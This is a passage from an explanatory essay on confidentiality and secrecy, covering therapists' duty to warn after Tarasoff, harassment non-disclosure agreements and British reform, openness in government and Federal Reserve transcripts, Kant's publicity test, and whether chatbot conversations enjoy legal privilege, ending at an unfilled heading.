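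The pupils were judging an imaginary doctor, and people don't always do what they say they would. Other research has had similar results, though. In *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), a survey of high school students, 86 per cent of those with a regular doctor said they would see that doctor about a physical illness, but only 57 per cent would do so about pregnancy, AIDS or drugs if they wanted to keep the matter private. Reuters Health's *When doctors explain privacy, teens raise more sensitive topics* describes an American study in which young people who had discussed confidentiality with a doctor were more likely to raise such topics, although doctors may discuss confidentiality more with patients who are already talkative.

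A doctor whom the law obliges to report child abuse can't truthfully promise complete confidentiality. When the promise mentioned exceptions, the share of patients returning was roughly ten points lower than when it was unconditional, but still higher than when the doctor said nothing about confidentiality.

### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar was an outpatient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley. He told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. This account comes from her parents' legal complaint, which no trial had yet tested.

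Moore and two psychiatrists decided that Poddar should go into a mental hospital for observation. Moore told the campus police and wrote to their chief for help. Officers picked Poddar up, thought he seemed rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tatiana. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter, had Moore's notes destroyed, and ordered that nobody detain Poddar. No one warned Tatiana or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share a flat with him near her home, and on 27 October, shortly after she came back, he went to her house and killed her.

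Moore had already broken Poddar's confidence by telling the campus police, who could detain Poddar briefly and then had to judge for themselves whether he was dangerous. But Moore didn't warn Tatiana Tarasoff, who could have refused to open the door to Poddar.

Tarasoff's parents sued. Courts don't usually hold one person responsible for failing to control or warn about another, but they make exceptions for special relationships. They had long held doctors liable, for example, for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974), the California Supreme Court extended this reasoning to therapists. A therapist who concluded, or should have concluded, that only a warning would avert the danger had to give one. The judges added that the "bungled" attempt to confine Poddar might have put him off further therapy and so made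 him more dangerous. By treating a clumsy disclosure as a possible cause of the violence, they conceded a good deal of what Stevens later argued.

The California Supreme Court heard the case again and replaced its ruling. Under *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a therapist must use reasonable care to *protect* the intended victim. Depending on the case, the therapist may have to warn the victim, tell someone who will pass on the warning, call the police or do something else. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*, an article in a psychiatric journal, includes putting the patient in hospital among the options. The change matters because a warning can be useless, for example when the victim has nowhere to go, or unnecessary, for example when the patient agrees to enter hospital.

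The therapists couldn't be held liable for failing to confine Poddar, because a statute gave public employees immunity for such decisions. The police owed Tatiana no legal duty, because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar.

Justice Mathew Tobriner summed up the majority's view: "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." He wanted therapists to disclose only what was necessary to avert the danger, to do so discreetly, and not to report threats routinely.

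### Does a duty to warn save lives?

The university and the American Psychiatric Association had told the judges that such a duty would keep violent people out of therapy. Tobriner called this speculative. Since 1965, California had not applied the therapist's privilege when disclosure was necessary to prevent danger. Therapists had also expected an earlier ruling to ruin their work, and it didn't seem to have done so.

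Justice William Clark, dissenting, predicted "a net increase in violence". He thought that some people would avoid treatment, others would hide their violent thoughts, and those whose therapists reported them would lose the trust that made treatment work. He also thought that therapists afraid of lawsuits would lock up harmless patients.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what they disagreed about. Suppose 100 people in a city would each attack someone if untreated, and 80 of them would see a therapist who never breaks a confidence. If treatment works for half of those 80, it prevents 40 attacks. Now suppose that therapists must warn victims, and that a warning prevents one in five of the attacks that treatment doesn't. If 70 people still come, treatment prevents 35 attacks and warnings prevent 7 of the other 35, for a total of 42. If only 60 come, the total is 36. The duty prevents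 more attacks than it causes as long as no more than 13 of the original 80 stay away. This calculation is generous to Tobriner, because it assumes that the duty doesn't make treatment less effective for those who still come.

The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011) that laws requiring therapists to warn raised a state's homicide rate by about 5 per cent. In a state with 400 homicides a year, that would mean about 20 more deaths a year. He published the study in a law and economics journal as *Doing Their Duty* (2014).

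He sorted the states' laws from 1981 to 2003 into those that required a warning, those that only permitted one, and those that did neither. States adopted their laws in different years, so he could compare homicide rates before and after. He used a fixed-effects model, which essentially compares each state with itself at other times, so a state that has always been violent doesn't distort the result merely because it also has a duty to warn.

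The method doesn't remove causes that change over time. Homicide rose in much of the country during the 1980s, and about half the states had adopted some version of the rule by 1986. If a run of killings, or one notorious killing, led legislators and judges to adopt the rule, then the killings caused the law rather than the other way round. Edwards reports that his result held up under different versions of the model and under tests meant to expose a false finding, which supports the result but can't rule out this explanation. His data begin five years after the California ruling, so they can't show what happened there when the ruling took effect.

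The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. Edwards cites UK research that attributes about 10 per cent of homicides to people recently in contact with mental health services. If the American share is similar, recent patients commit 10 of every 100 homicides, and a 5 per cent rise in all homicides adds five more. The laws would have had to cause one extra killing for every two that recent patients already committed. That is a large effect, though not impossible, since some of the extra killers would be people whom the law had deterred from ever seeing a therapist.

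Edwards relied on surveys of therapists for evidence that patients avoided therapy, which he didn't observe directly. In 1993, 60 per cent of the therapists said that patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive matters. He notes that therapists have an interest in saying so, because the duty exposes them to lawsuits. His study is some evidence that Clark was right about the direction of the effect, but rather poor evidence of its size.

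### Lawyers, doctors and clergy

Lawyers may break a confidence in fewer circumstances than therapists, and they have more choice about it. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adapted, a lawyer may reveal what is needed to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, but doesn't have to. The 1983 version was stricter, allowing disclosure to prevent violence only if the client was about to commit the crime and the harm was imminent. Some people had wanted lawyers to disclose more. *Limits to Attorney-Client Confidentiality* (1985) describes drafts that would have made lawyers disclose perjury by their clients and evidence against them.

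A lawyer has good reason to keep quiet about a crime the client has already committed, because an accused person who can't tell his lawyer the truth can't get a proper defence. That reason doesn't apply if the client wants help with another crime. A man may tell his lawyer in confidence that he defrauded his investors, but if he asks her how to defraud more investors, lawyer-client privilege doesn't cover the conversation, under what is called the crime-fraud exception.

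Doctors have had a broader exception, at least on paper. The American Medical Association's principles of 1957, which Tobriner quoted, let a doctor reveal a confidence if the law required it or if disclosure became necessary to protect the welfare of the patient or the community. Almost anything might affect the welfare of the community, so the rule gives patients little idea of what is safe to say. According to Appelbaum, a professor of psychiatry, the American Psychiatric Association also accepts exceptions but urges its members to err towards silence when unsure.

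Cardi (2009), in *A Pluralistic Analysis of the Therapist/Physician Duty to Warn Third Parties*, examines an oddity in how American law treats therapists and other doctors. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs, says that therapists must warn foreseeable victims but takes no position on other doctors. Yet a doctor who diagnoses tuberculosis knows fairly well how it spreads and who lives with the patient, while a psychiatrist has to guess what the patient will decide to do. If reliable prediction were the main consideration, the duty would fall on other doctors first.

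Canon law forbids a Catholic priest to betray a penitent for any reason, though he can urge a murderer who confesses to go to the police. One could defend this rule as useful, since a murderer who trusts the priest may let himself be persuaded. But the church regards confession as a sacrament and would keep the rule even if the evidence showed that it wasn't useful. Many American states require clergy to report child abuse but exempt what they hear in confession. Someone who doesn't share the faith can defend that exemption only by its usefulness, and this argument is no stronger for a priest than for a therapist. Still, if states removed the exemption, priests might well go to prison rather than comply, as journalists have done to protect their sources, and the state would learn nothing.

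### When to speak

Arizona's duty-to-warn law, as Edwards quotes it, applies when a patient has explicitly threatened an identifiable victim with imminent death or serious physical harm, and apparently has the intent and ability to carry out the threat.

Only serious harm justifies breaking a confidence, because every exception makes patients more guarded. When *Jaffee* was decided, the social worker's privilege in Delaware and Idaho did not cover anything about a "harmful act". Scalia doubted that a therapist who could promise so little confidentiality would reassure anybody. An exception only for threats to life would inhibit patients much less, because most of them have no such plans to disclose.

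The harm also has to be likely. Ruth, the office manager with bipolar disorder, might tell her psychiatrist that she could kill Tom. Many patients say such things and very few act on them, as Tobriner acknowledged. If she has bought a gun and knows when Tom leaves for work, she is more likely to act on the threat.

Imminence matters mostly because a therapist who has time can try other options. If Ruth is angry but has no plan, her psychiatrist can see her more often, adjust her medication or persuade her to take some leave. But harm can also be slow and certain. A client may tell his lawyer that his factory is leaking poison into a town's water and that people will start dying in five years. The lawyers' rule no longer requires the danger to be imminent. That seems right, provided the lawyer first tries to get the client to stop the leak.

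An identifiable victim gives the therapist someone to warn. Tobriner refused to make this a rigid requirement, because a therapist need not investigate who the victim is but can sometimes work out a name with a moment's thought. The California Supreme Court read the duty more narrowly in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A young offender had said that if he was released he would kill a child in the neighbourhood. The county released him without warning anyone, and he killed a boy within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn because he had threatened no particular child. This is a reasonable limit on warnings, since a vague alarm to a whole district may do little good. But the lack of a named victim is a poor reason to do nothing, because the boy was in as much danger as if the killer had named him.

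Somebody also has to judge whether a case meets the conditions, and therapists aren't very good at it. Clark cited 989 people whom psychiatrists had considered too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. A court ruling led to their transfer to ordinary hospitals anyway, and in the next year only seven did or threatened anything dangerous enough to send them back. Many were still in hospital, which may have kept the number down, but the psychiatrists had plainly expected far worse. Tobriner answered that saving lives justified unnecessary warnings, and that in this case the therapists had allegedly predicted the killing correctly.

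Justice Stanley Mosk proposed a compromise. He agreed that therapists who actually predict violence must act, but objected to holding them liable for violence they only *should* have predicted, which he called "the wonderland of clairvoyance". Under his rule, a therapist could avoid liability by taking care not to form an opinion, but therapists would be less tempted to report everyone. Judges do tend to look back at what a therapist ought to have known. Ravitz (2021), in *Judicial Decision Making and the Duty To Warn*, analysed seventeen state appeal cases and found that negligence and foreseeability came up most often and did most to determine the outcome.

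A therapist considering whether to break a patient's confidence faces two separate questions: how likely the patient is to attack someone, and how much risk justifies the breach. She knows the patient, so she is usually the best available judge of the likelihood, even if she isn't a good one. But her training doesn't equip her to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to save one life. The public should settle that by law, so that patients know the rule before they speak.

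Even a justified disclosure should go only to people who can prevent the harm. Ruth's psychiatrist can warn Tom that he is in danger without mentioning her lithium. The warning also doesn't oblige the psychiatrist to repeat her words in court after the danger has passed. Stevens accepted in a footnote that the privilege must give way when disclosure is the only way to avert a serious threat. According to the evidence treatise chapter *Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege*, some federal courts have read the footnote as letting therapists testify against patients who made threats, while others hold that a duty to warn doesn't extend to testimony. The second reading fits the purpose of the exception better, because later testimony protects nobody from the original threat.

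## When does secrecy protect the powerful instead?

A therapist's patient, a tenant in a polling booth and a pregnant employee all hide something from people who could hurt them. When an employer pays a harassed worker never to talk about the harassment, the secrecy protects the more powerful party instead. It endangers whoever works for the harasser next and saves the company from answering for what it allowed. The employer can still defend it with familiar arguments, saying that both sides agreed to it, that it concerns private matters and that publicity would be painful.

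### The case against secrecy

Jeremy Bentham thought that governments should work in the open unless they had a specific reason not to. He wrote that "secrecy is an instrument of conspiracy", a line the quotation site WIST traces to his essay "On Publicity", and concluded that a regular government should not make a system of it. He argued that officials have more chances than other people to enrich themselves and their friends, so they need stronger reasons to resist the temptation, and the most dependable reason is that the public is watching. Bentham accepted the objection that this treats legislators as suspects, and asked whom people should distrust if not those with great authority and great temptations to abuse it.

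Bentham allowed exceptions to publicity. A legislature could close its doors if publicity would help an enemy, hurt innocent people needlessly or punish guilty ones too harshly. He thought secrecy generally suitable for elections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity*. Although he wanted ministers to face public opinion, he also designed the Sotimion, a residence where unmarried pregnant women could hide from it. According to *Secrecy or Silence with Her Finger on Her Mouth*, the plan shows that he valued concealment as a way to prevent the harm that publicity can do.

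Catharine MacKinnon criticized the norm that keeps the state out of the home. In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis had defended privacy as "the right to be let alone". MacKinnon described it as a right that lets men "oppress women one at a time". There was plenty of evidence for her view in the law. In England, for example, a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife until the House of Lords abandoned that rule in 1991.

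Her argument is only partly about secrecy. Neighbours often heard the beatings through the wall, and police officers who came to the door could often see what had happened but left anyway. The husband was safe because people thought it improper to act on what they knew, and making the house more transparent would not have changed that. Secrecy mattered more for the wife who had told nobody, perhaps because her husband had cut her off from anyone she could tell.

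The philosopher Anita Allen drew almost the opposite lesson from the same abuses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wants the law to give women more privacy, including anonymity for victims in rape cases. A court can then expose what a man did without identifying his victim.

Sissela Bok objects to secrecy in the hands of people with power. Her book opens with a warning that people use secrecy "to oppress and exclude", according to Time's *The Public Life of Secrecy*. In a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, she adds that secret practices "tend to spread and invite abuse". For example, an official who hides a failed project also has to hide the invoices, and then an auditor's letter asking about them. By then, several colleagues have something to lose if the story comes out.

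Bok also thought that secrecy harms the judgement of the people who practise it, because nobody outside can tell them they are wrong. A man who hides a foolish investment from his wife has this problem too, but he mostly harms his own household. A defence ministry that hides a foolish war plan can get thousands of people killed before anyone outside can criticise it. This is a good reason to demand more openness from the powerful, even if they are no more dishonest than anyone else.

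### Buying silence

A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract in which someone promises not to reveal certain information. Companies use NDAs to protect inventions and customer lists, and few people object to that. Employers also put them into settlements with workers who have complained of harassment.

Suppose a sales director harasses Priya in 2019. Her claim is worth about £25,000, and the company offers her £40,000 if she never discusses what happened. She accepts and leaves. Megan takes over her job, and in 2021 he harasses her as well. Megan complains, but it is her word against his. Priya's account would have given her evidence of a pattern. She could also have asked for much more money, because an earlier warning would put the company in a far worse position. Megan thinks she is the only one, settles for £20,000 and signs the same promise, so neither woman can warn Joanne,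 who starts the following month.

Priya received an extra £15,000 for something that belonged partly to Megan and Joanne, who had no say in the deal. Economists call a cost like this, which falls on people outside a bargain, an externality. Priya may care a great deal about other women, but she doesn't know who they are or whether there will be any, whereas she knows she would lose the money if she refused. *Concept for*, a briefing by the law firm Stephens Scown, reports that campaigners have long argued that employers use these clauses to let harassment carry on. Zelda Perkins, a former assistant to the film producer Harvey Weinstein, signed such an agreement in 1998 and broke it publicly in 2017, after other women had accused him.

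Some victims want a non-disclosure agreement. They may not want a future employer to find their name in a news story about harassment, or their parents to hear about it. They may need the money, or want the matter to be over. If they can't promise silence, the company has less reason to settle early, and they may have to describe what happened in front of a tribunal while the company's barrister tries to make them look like liars.

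But Priya doesn't need a contract to keep her own secret, only a promise that the company won't talk. A clause that binds the company and leaves her free would protect her privacy completely, and if she changed her mind in 2021, she could help Megan. She would lose only the money for her silence. That is a real loss, but the company was paying for the power to keep Megan ignorant. The law imposes a similar loss on voters when it protects everybody else by preventing them from selling proof of how they voted.

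British law is moving in this direction. The Employment Rights Act 2025 adds section 202A to an older employment statute. According to the ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), the section will void any part of an agreement between a worker and an employer that stops the worker from speaking about harassment or discrimination, but it will not affect NDAs that protect sensitive business information. Blake Morgan's *Important changes proposed for non-disclosure agreements* notes that discrimination here includes discrimination over pregnancy and maternity, and BDBF's *Employment Rights Act 2025* notes that the rule covers misconduct by fellow workers as well as by the employer.

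The government consulted on the details until July 2026 and expects the ban to take effect in 2027. The ban won't apply to existing agreements, so Priya's promise would still bind her. But since 6 April 2026, a worker who reports sexual harassment can count as a whistleblower, according to CMS's *Discrimination and harassment changes*, and the UK Government's *Non-disclosure agreements factsheet* confirms that no NDA can prevent legally protected whistleblowing. Priya could therefore report the director to a suitable authority, though she still couldn't freely tell Megan.

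The hardest part of the new law is how to treat workers who want confidentiality. DLA Piper's *Employment Rights Act Preparing for change* describes plans for "excepted agreements", which could still bind a worker if she has taken independent legal advice, given informed consent in writing and had time to change her mind. Even then, she could speak to certain people, such as lawyers, regulators and union representatives.

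These conditions protect a worker who is hurried or badly informed, but they do much less for one who understands what she is agreeing to and needs the money. A company could let workers know that it will pay £25,000, or £40,000 to those who say they want an excepted agreement, and most workers would then say they want one. Parliament could require employers to pay the same either way, but this would be difficult to enforce because employers decide how much to offer.

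American legislators have tried other divisions. The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 makes NDAs about sexual harassment unenforceable only if the worker signed them before the dispute began, so it would not have affected Priya's settlement. A 2018 California law goes further. Once someone has filed a claim with a court or an agency, a settlement can't hide the facts of sexual harassment, but it can hide the amount paid and, if the victim asks, her identity. This is close to the separation Allen wanted.

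### Do powerful bodies need closed rooms?

Dorota Mokrosinska argues in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) that the principles behind open government also leave room for some secrecy. Citizens have a right to know what their representatives are doing, but they also authorise those representatives to make laws, including laws about which information officials may withhold. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) follows the political theorist Dennis Thompson and also treats the conflict as one within democracy. Voters want to hold officials to account, but they also want them to carry out policies that would fail if everyone knew about them. Voters don't expect a finance minister, for example, to announce a devaluation a week in advance.

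Deliberation is a harder case than devaluation, because officials in a closed meeting may be hiding only how they reached a decision. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster held that an audience changes how people argue, through what he called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his account has two steps. First, a politician who speaks in public can't say he supports a tariff because he owns a steelworks, so he says it will protect jobs. Later, when a policy would protect jobs but cost him money, he looks like a fraud if he opposes it. He may even come to believe what he has been saying, since people find it uncomfortable to say one thing and think another.

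Behind closed doors, people are free from public pressure and can bargain openly for what they want. They can also think aloud. The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 to write the US Constitution kept their debates secret. James Madison, who took the fullest notes, believed that if the members had committed themselves in public, they would have felt bound to defend their first opinions, whereas in private they remained "open to the force of argument".

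The secret debates at the Constitutional Convention also produced an ugly bargain over slavery. Delegates from the Deep South wanted to go on importing slaves, and northern delegates wanted Congress to be able to regulate shipping by a simple majority. They agreed that Congress could not ban the slave trade before 1808, and in return the southerners dropped their demand for a two-thirds vote on shipping laws. The bargain illustrates Elster's warning that total secrecy makes partisan interests and vote-trading more prominent. He thinks full publicity also causes harm, because speakers play to the audience and try to outbid each other.

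He therefore recommends that committees discuss in private and a full assembly debate in public, so that any deal has to be defended there. State conventions similarly debated the finished Constitution before approving it. But enslaved people, whom the clause about 1808 harmed most, had no vote in those conventions, so they could not stop the clause even though anyone could read it.

Elster's claim about audiences doesn't always hold. The political scientist Daniel Naurin studied industry lobbyists in the European Union and found that they already appealed to the common good in private, and appealed more to their own interests in public. The sociologist Nina Eliasoph had noticed the same pattern among American activists, who talked about justice in private and about their own families in public. Lobbyists and activists may differ from legislators, because people expect them to represent somebody.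 But an audience evidently civilises speakers only if it disapproves of selfishness in people like them.

The political theorist Simone Chambers thinks publicity can also lower the quality of argument by forcing speakers to give reasons that appeal to everyone, which tend to be shallow. But a closed discussion can be deep and still ignore people who aren't in the room. The Independent Institute's *Nobody wants to be perfectly transparent*, which reviews Brian Kogelmann's book on secret government, points out that openness lets citizens of different religions and cultures check whether anyone is representing them. *Why the deliberative ideal justifies publicity* argues that even if publicity damages deliberation, the damage isn't enough to justify secrecy.

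### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates in the United States. From the 1970s its staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the central bank to be more open, most members learned that the staff had typed up the recordings and kept the transcripts. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", but the bank soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later the new ones, each after five years.

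Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used this accident to compare how people talk in private and on the record. In theory, members who expect outsiders to judge them should prepare harder (the discipline effect) and avoid standing out in case they turn out to be wrong (the conformity effect). Ellen Meade and David Stasavage had already found that members voiced disagreement with the chairman less often after 1993, but had not looked for a benefit from speaking on the record.

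Hansen and colleagues studied the four years on either side of the change, focusing on the 19 members who were serving when it happened. They counted words, questions and numbers. They also used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often occur together (such as "wages", "hiring" and "unemployment") and estimates how much of each speech belongs to each group. This let them measure how many subjects each member covered and how closely members followed their colleagues. They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members gave prepared views on the economy. In the second, Greenspan set out the policy he favoured and the others responded.

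After 1993, members spoke about 30 per cent more words in the policy discussion but asked 29 per cent fewer questions. These averages prove little, because the economy had also changed and staff had begun to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interruptions. The researchers therefore compared newer members with experienced ones. Newer members still have reputations to make, so they should care more about publication, whereas a recession or a change in editing should affect everyone at the meeting. The table shows how much more a newcomer's behaviour changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve system.

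| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | no clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | no clear difference | −52% |

In the prepared part, newcomers also spent more time on data and raised a wider range of subjects than before, as one would expect if they were preparing more. In the policy discussion they covered fewer subjects, and the model rated them as less likely to dissent. These differences almost entirely disappeared in a test that used October 1990 as a false date for the change, so they were probably not part of an older trend.

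The members might have moved their real arguments elsewhere. Before each meeting, Greenspan used to visit the governors, who worked in the same buildings in Washington. But the results were stronger among the presidents of the regional banks, who had fewer chances to talk to him informally.

It is less certain whether publication helped overall. Hansen and colleagues scored each member's influence by checking whether other members went on to talk about the subjects that member had raised, giving more weight to influential members. Newcomers' influence rose, including on Greenspan, and the researchers concluded that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity.

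One version of this score compares what a member says about policy at one meeting with what others say at the next. If the shared agenda carries over, newcomers who stick to it will score well even if they have persuaded nobody. Another version, which follows subjects within a single meeting, largely avoids this problem because newcomers had become less like their colleagues in the economic discussion. On that version, their influence rose by only about 2 to 7 per cent. Neither version measures whether the committee set better interest rates.

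Greenspan was right that people would speak less freely, but he left out that they would also prepare more. The study gives a committee some reason to delay publication or to keep part of its discussion informal. It gives very little support for hiding the record permanently, since this committee continued to function even though every word would be published five years later.

### Kant's test and Thompson's

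In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that actions that affect other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity", where a maxim is the rule on which someone acts. The test is to imagine announcing the rule. If the announcement would defeat the rule's purpose or turn everyone against it, the rule is unjust. Kant's example is a large state that plans to take over a small neighbour whose land divides its territory. If it announced the plan, the small states would unite against it.

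Kant said that his publicity test works in only one direction. A rule that fails is unjust, but a rule that passes may still be unjust. A sufficiently powerful despot can announce that he will execute rebels, because nobody can stop him. The test is therefore less effective against more powerful people, who have less need to hide their plans.

The test's result also depends on how precisely one states the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of police who plan a surprise operation against a local mafia. If they announced the date, the mafiosi would hide, so a rule that includes the date fails, although nobody thinks the operation is unjust. A rule that says only that police may surprise criminals passes. The philosopher David Luban suggests that defeat by publicity should count against a rule only if the people who would defeat it have morally good grounds for doing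 so, as the small states do when they unite but the mafiosi do not when they hide.

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held nearly the opposite view to Kant's. He thought some acts might be right only if they stayed secret. A few lies might do more good than harm, for instance, but if everyone knew such lies were acceptable, people would lie far too much. He added that this opinion should itself be kept fairly quiet. Sidgwick may be right about the occasional lie between friends, but a government that adopted his view could use it to excuse anything, and nobody outside the government would know enough to challenge it.

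Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, offered a test for institutions that keep secrets. According to *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, he required that the secrecy be necessary and that there be "second order publicity about first order secrecy". Second-order publicity means that the rules for keeping secrets are open, even though the secrets stay hidden. Citizens can find out what kinds of thing officials may conceal, for how long and under whose supervision, and can try to change those rules. American agencies, for example, sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, but people know that agencies may answer this way and can argue about when they should. Sidgwick's doctrine would fail this test because he wanted the rule to be secret too.

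Necessity is the weaker of Thompson's conditions. The Blog of the APA (2026) describes a common defense of it, that citizens' right to accountability holds until a threat becomes grave enough to override it. But the officials who want secrecy usually hold the evidence about the threat, so they end up deciding when their own accountability stops.

### An undercover officer, a jury and a settlement

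Suppose the police send an officer to join a drug gang. Kant's test raises the same problem here as in the mafia case, and Luban's repair deals with it. Second-order publicity is also easy to satisfy, because Parliament can pass a law saying who may authorise such operations, and the officer can give evidence at the trial.

Both tests work less well once an undercover officer has joined a group. From 1968, undercover officers from London's Metropolitan Police spied on political groups, and several had long sexual relationships with women who didn't know their real identities. A government can announce without much difficulty that police may infiltrate groups that threaten public order, but it can't so easily announce that officers may sleep with the people they spy on, a rule the women would have had excellent grounds for resisting. Someone who tests only the broader rule will miss the abuse.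 Second-order publicity would have caught it only if the public rules had specified what officers could do on duty, or if a supervisor from outside the police had checked what they were doing.

A public rule can also be a bad one. In the Abscam operation, which began in 1978, FBI agents posing as representatives of a rich Arab sheikh offered bribes to American politicians. Kirkus Reviews reports Bok's remark that such operations seldom do more than document the crimes they generate. Voters may know that the police do this and approve, particularly if they don't expect the police to tempt them.

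Jury secrecy easily passes both tests. Everyone knows that jurors deliberate in private, and announcing the practice doesn't defeat its purpose, which is to let them speak without fear of the defendant's friends or the newspapers. The evidence and the verdict are public, much as Elster would recommend. In England, a published law makes it a crime, in most cases, for a juror to reveal what the others said.

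Secret jury deliberations can hide a juror's prejudice. After a Colorado trial, two jurors reported that a third had argued for a conviction because the defendant was Mexican. His reasoning would fail Kant's publicity test, but nobody outside the jury could have applied the test while his reasoning stayed secret. In *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), the US Supreme Court ruled that secrecy must give way when there is clear evidence that racial bias led a juror to convict. This exception depends on another juror being willing to speak. If all twelve share the prejudice, the defendant has no way to show what went wrong, even if the rules are public.

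The company that settled with Priya and Megan was following a rule something like "pay each woman to keep quiet, so that the director can stay". If it announced that rule, women would refuse to work for him, and the next one he harassed would know she wasn't the first. They would be entitled to act on the information, so the rule fails even after Luban's repair. But the company's lawyers would describe the rule as "people may settle their disputes in confidence", which anyone can announce and most people accept.

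Kant gives no method for choosing between the two descriptions. One reasonable way is to choose the one that includes what the company would least like to announce. It would be happy to tell job applicants that it settles disputes in confidence, but not that it has settled two about the same man.

Second-order publicity is an even more doubtful test here, because the practice largely satisfied it. Employment lawyers, journalists and members of Parliament all knew that employers used NDAs in harassment cases, and a parliamentary committee recommended changing the law in 2019. This didn't help Megan, who needed to know about one particular agreement. The test works better if an independent person can see individual cases as well as the rules. Under the planned British law, a worker with an excepted agreement could still talk to a regulator. If Priya and Megan both did, the regulator could notice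 that they had named the same man before Joanne had to.

Thompson also suggested that citizens might consent to some secrecy if given the chance. For settlements, we can ask what a woman would agree to if she didn't yet know whether she would be the first woman the director harassed or the fourth. She would probably want the option of keeping her own name secret, and might accept a smaller payment in return for a rule that let earlier victims warn her. It is hard to see why she would agree to a rule that hid the director's name from her.

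## Should conversations with an AI system be confidential?

Priya knew that she had promised silence and what the company was paying for it, but people who confide in a chatbot often don't know what anyone has promised them. Suppose Ruth, the office manager with bipolar disorder, can't sleep and at midnight tells ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, what she told her psychiatrist on Tuesday: she stopped taking her lithium for ten days, and she finds her oldest friend tiring.

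A psychiatrist has a professional duty not to repeat what a patient tells her. OpenAI's obligations to keep users' chats private come mainly from its own privacy policy and from general laws about personal data. Since *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), American patients can also keep what they say in therapy out of federal court, but that privilege doesn't cover the same words typed to a chatbot.

Ruth could have one of these protections without the other. Even if OpenAI had to keep her words to itself, a court could still use a copy that somebody found on her laptop.

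### Who can read the conversation

The company that runs a chatbot can read users' conversations. Software scans them for signs of danger, and employees read some of those it flags. People also read conversations for routine reasons such as quality control. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'* mentions contractors who checked the quality of pictures from Microsoft's Copilot image editor and could see users' prompts and uploaded photographs. If an employer pays for the account, it may also be able to read the conversations, depending on the product and its settings.

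Opponents in a lawsuit can ask for chats as evidence, and the police can get them from the company or the user's devices, including with a warrant. The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* describes a University of Missouri student who reportedly told ChatGPT that he had damaged 17 parked cars and asked whether he would go to jail. Investigators found the chat on his phone, which he had let them examine.

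A user can also expose other people's secrets. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a trademark case between Airbnb and Alan Tillman, who had no lawyer. Tillman gave Codex, an OpenAI program that can work through files on a computer, access to documents that Airbnb had supplied under a court's confidentiality order. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his drive. On 2 December 2026, the judge ruled that giving the program access counted as submitting the files to it.

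### Heppner's 31 documents

Bradley Heppner, a company executive, learned in 2025 that prosecutors were investigating him for fraud. Without any suggestion from his lawyers, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself, which he later shared with them. Prosecutors charged him with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, and he pleaded not guilty. When FBI agents searched his home that November, they seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

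Heppner's lawyers claimed that the documents were privileged. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled on 10 February 2026 that they were not, and a week later published what he believed was the first American decision on the question. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) explains that lawyer-client privilege protects a communication only if it is between a client and a lawyer, they intend to keep it confidential and do so, and its purpose is to get or give legal advice.

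Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff thought that was enough to settle the matter. He also thought that Heppner could not have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their messages and Claude's replies, used them to train Claude, and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators, even without a subpoena.

Rakoff found the purpose of the exchanges harder to judge, because Heppner said he had meant to discuss the results with his lawyers. But they hadn't told him to use Claude. If they had, Rakoff suggested, Claude might have counted as something like a lawyer's agent, as an accountant can when a lawyer needs help understanding a client's books. Heppner couldn't make the documents privileged by giving them to his lawyers afterwards. He had also typed in information from his lawyers, and Rakoff held that he gave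 up any privilege over it by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

Rakoff's reasoning is weakest on confidentiality. Lawyers and clients have exchanged emails for decades through companies whose staff could technically read them. His better point was that Anthropic's policy said it would use the messages for its own purposes and might voluntarily give them to others. But then the result depends on the policy's terms, and a company could change the result by offering better ones.

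Quoting the legal scholar Ira Robbins, Rakoff also argued more broadly that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client loyalty and is subject to discipline. He added that no such relationship could exist between a user and Claude. Being subject to discipline seems to matter more here than being human. A client can trust a lawyer partly because a lawyer who misuses a secret may lose the right to practise. That penalty can't apply to Claude, but legislators could impose a duty of loyalty on Anthropic and punish the company for breaching it.

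### Is a chatbot more like a notepad or a colleague?

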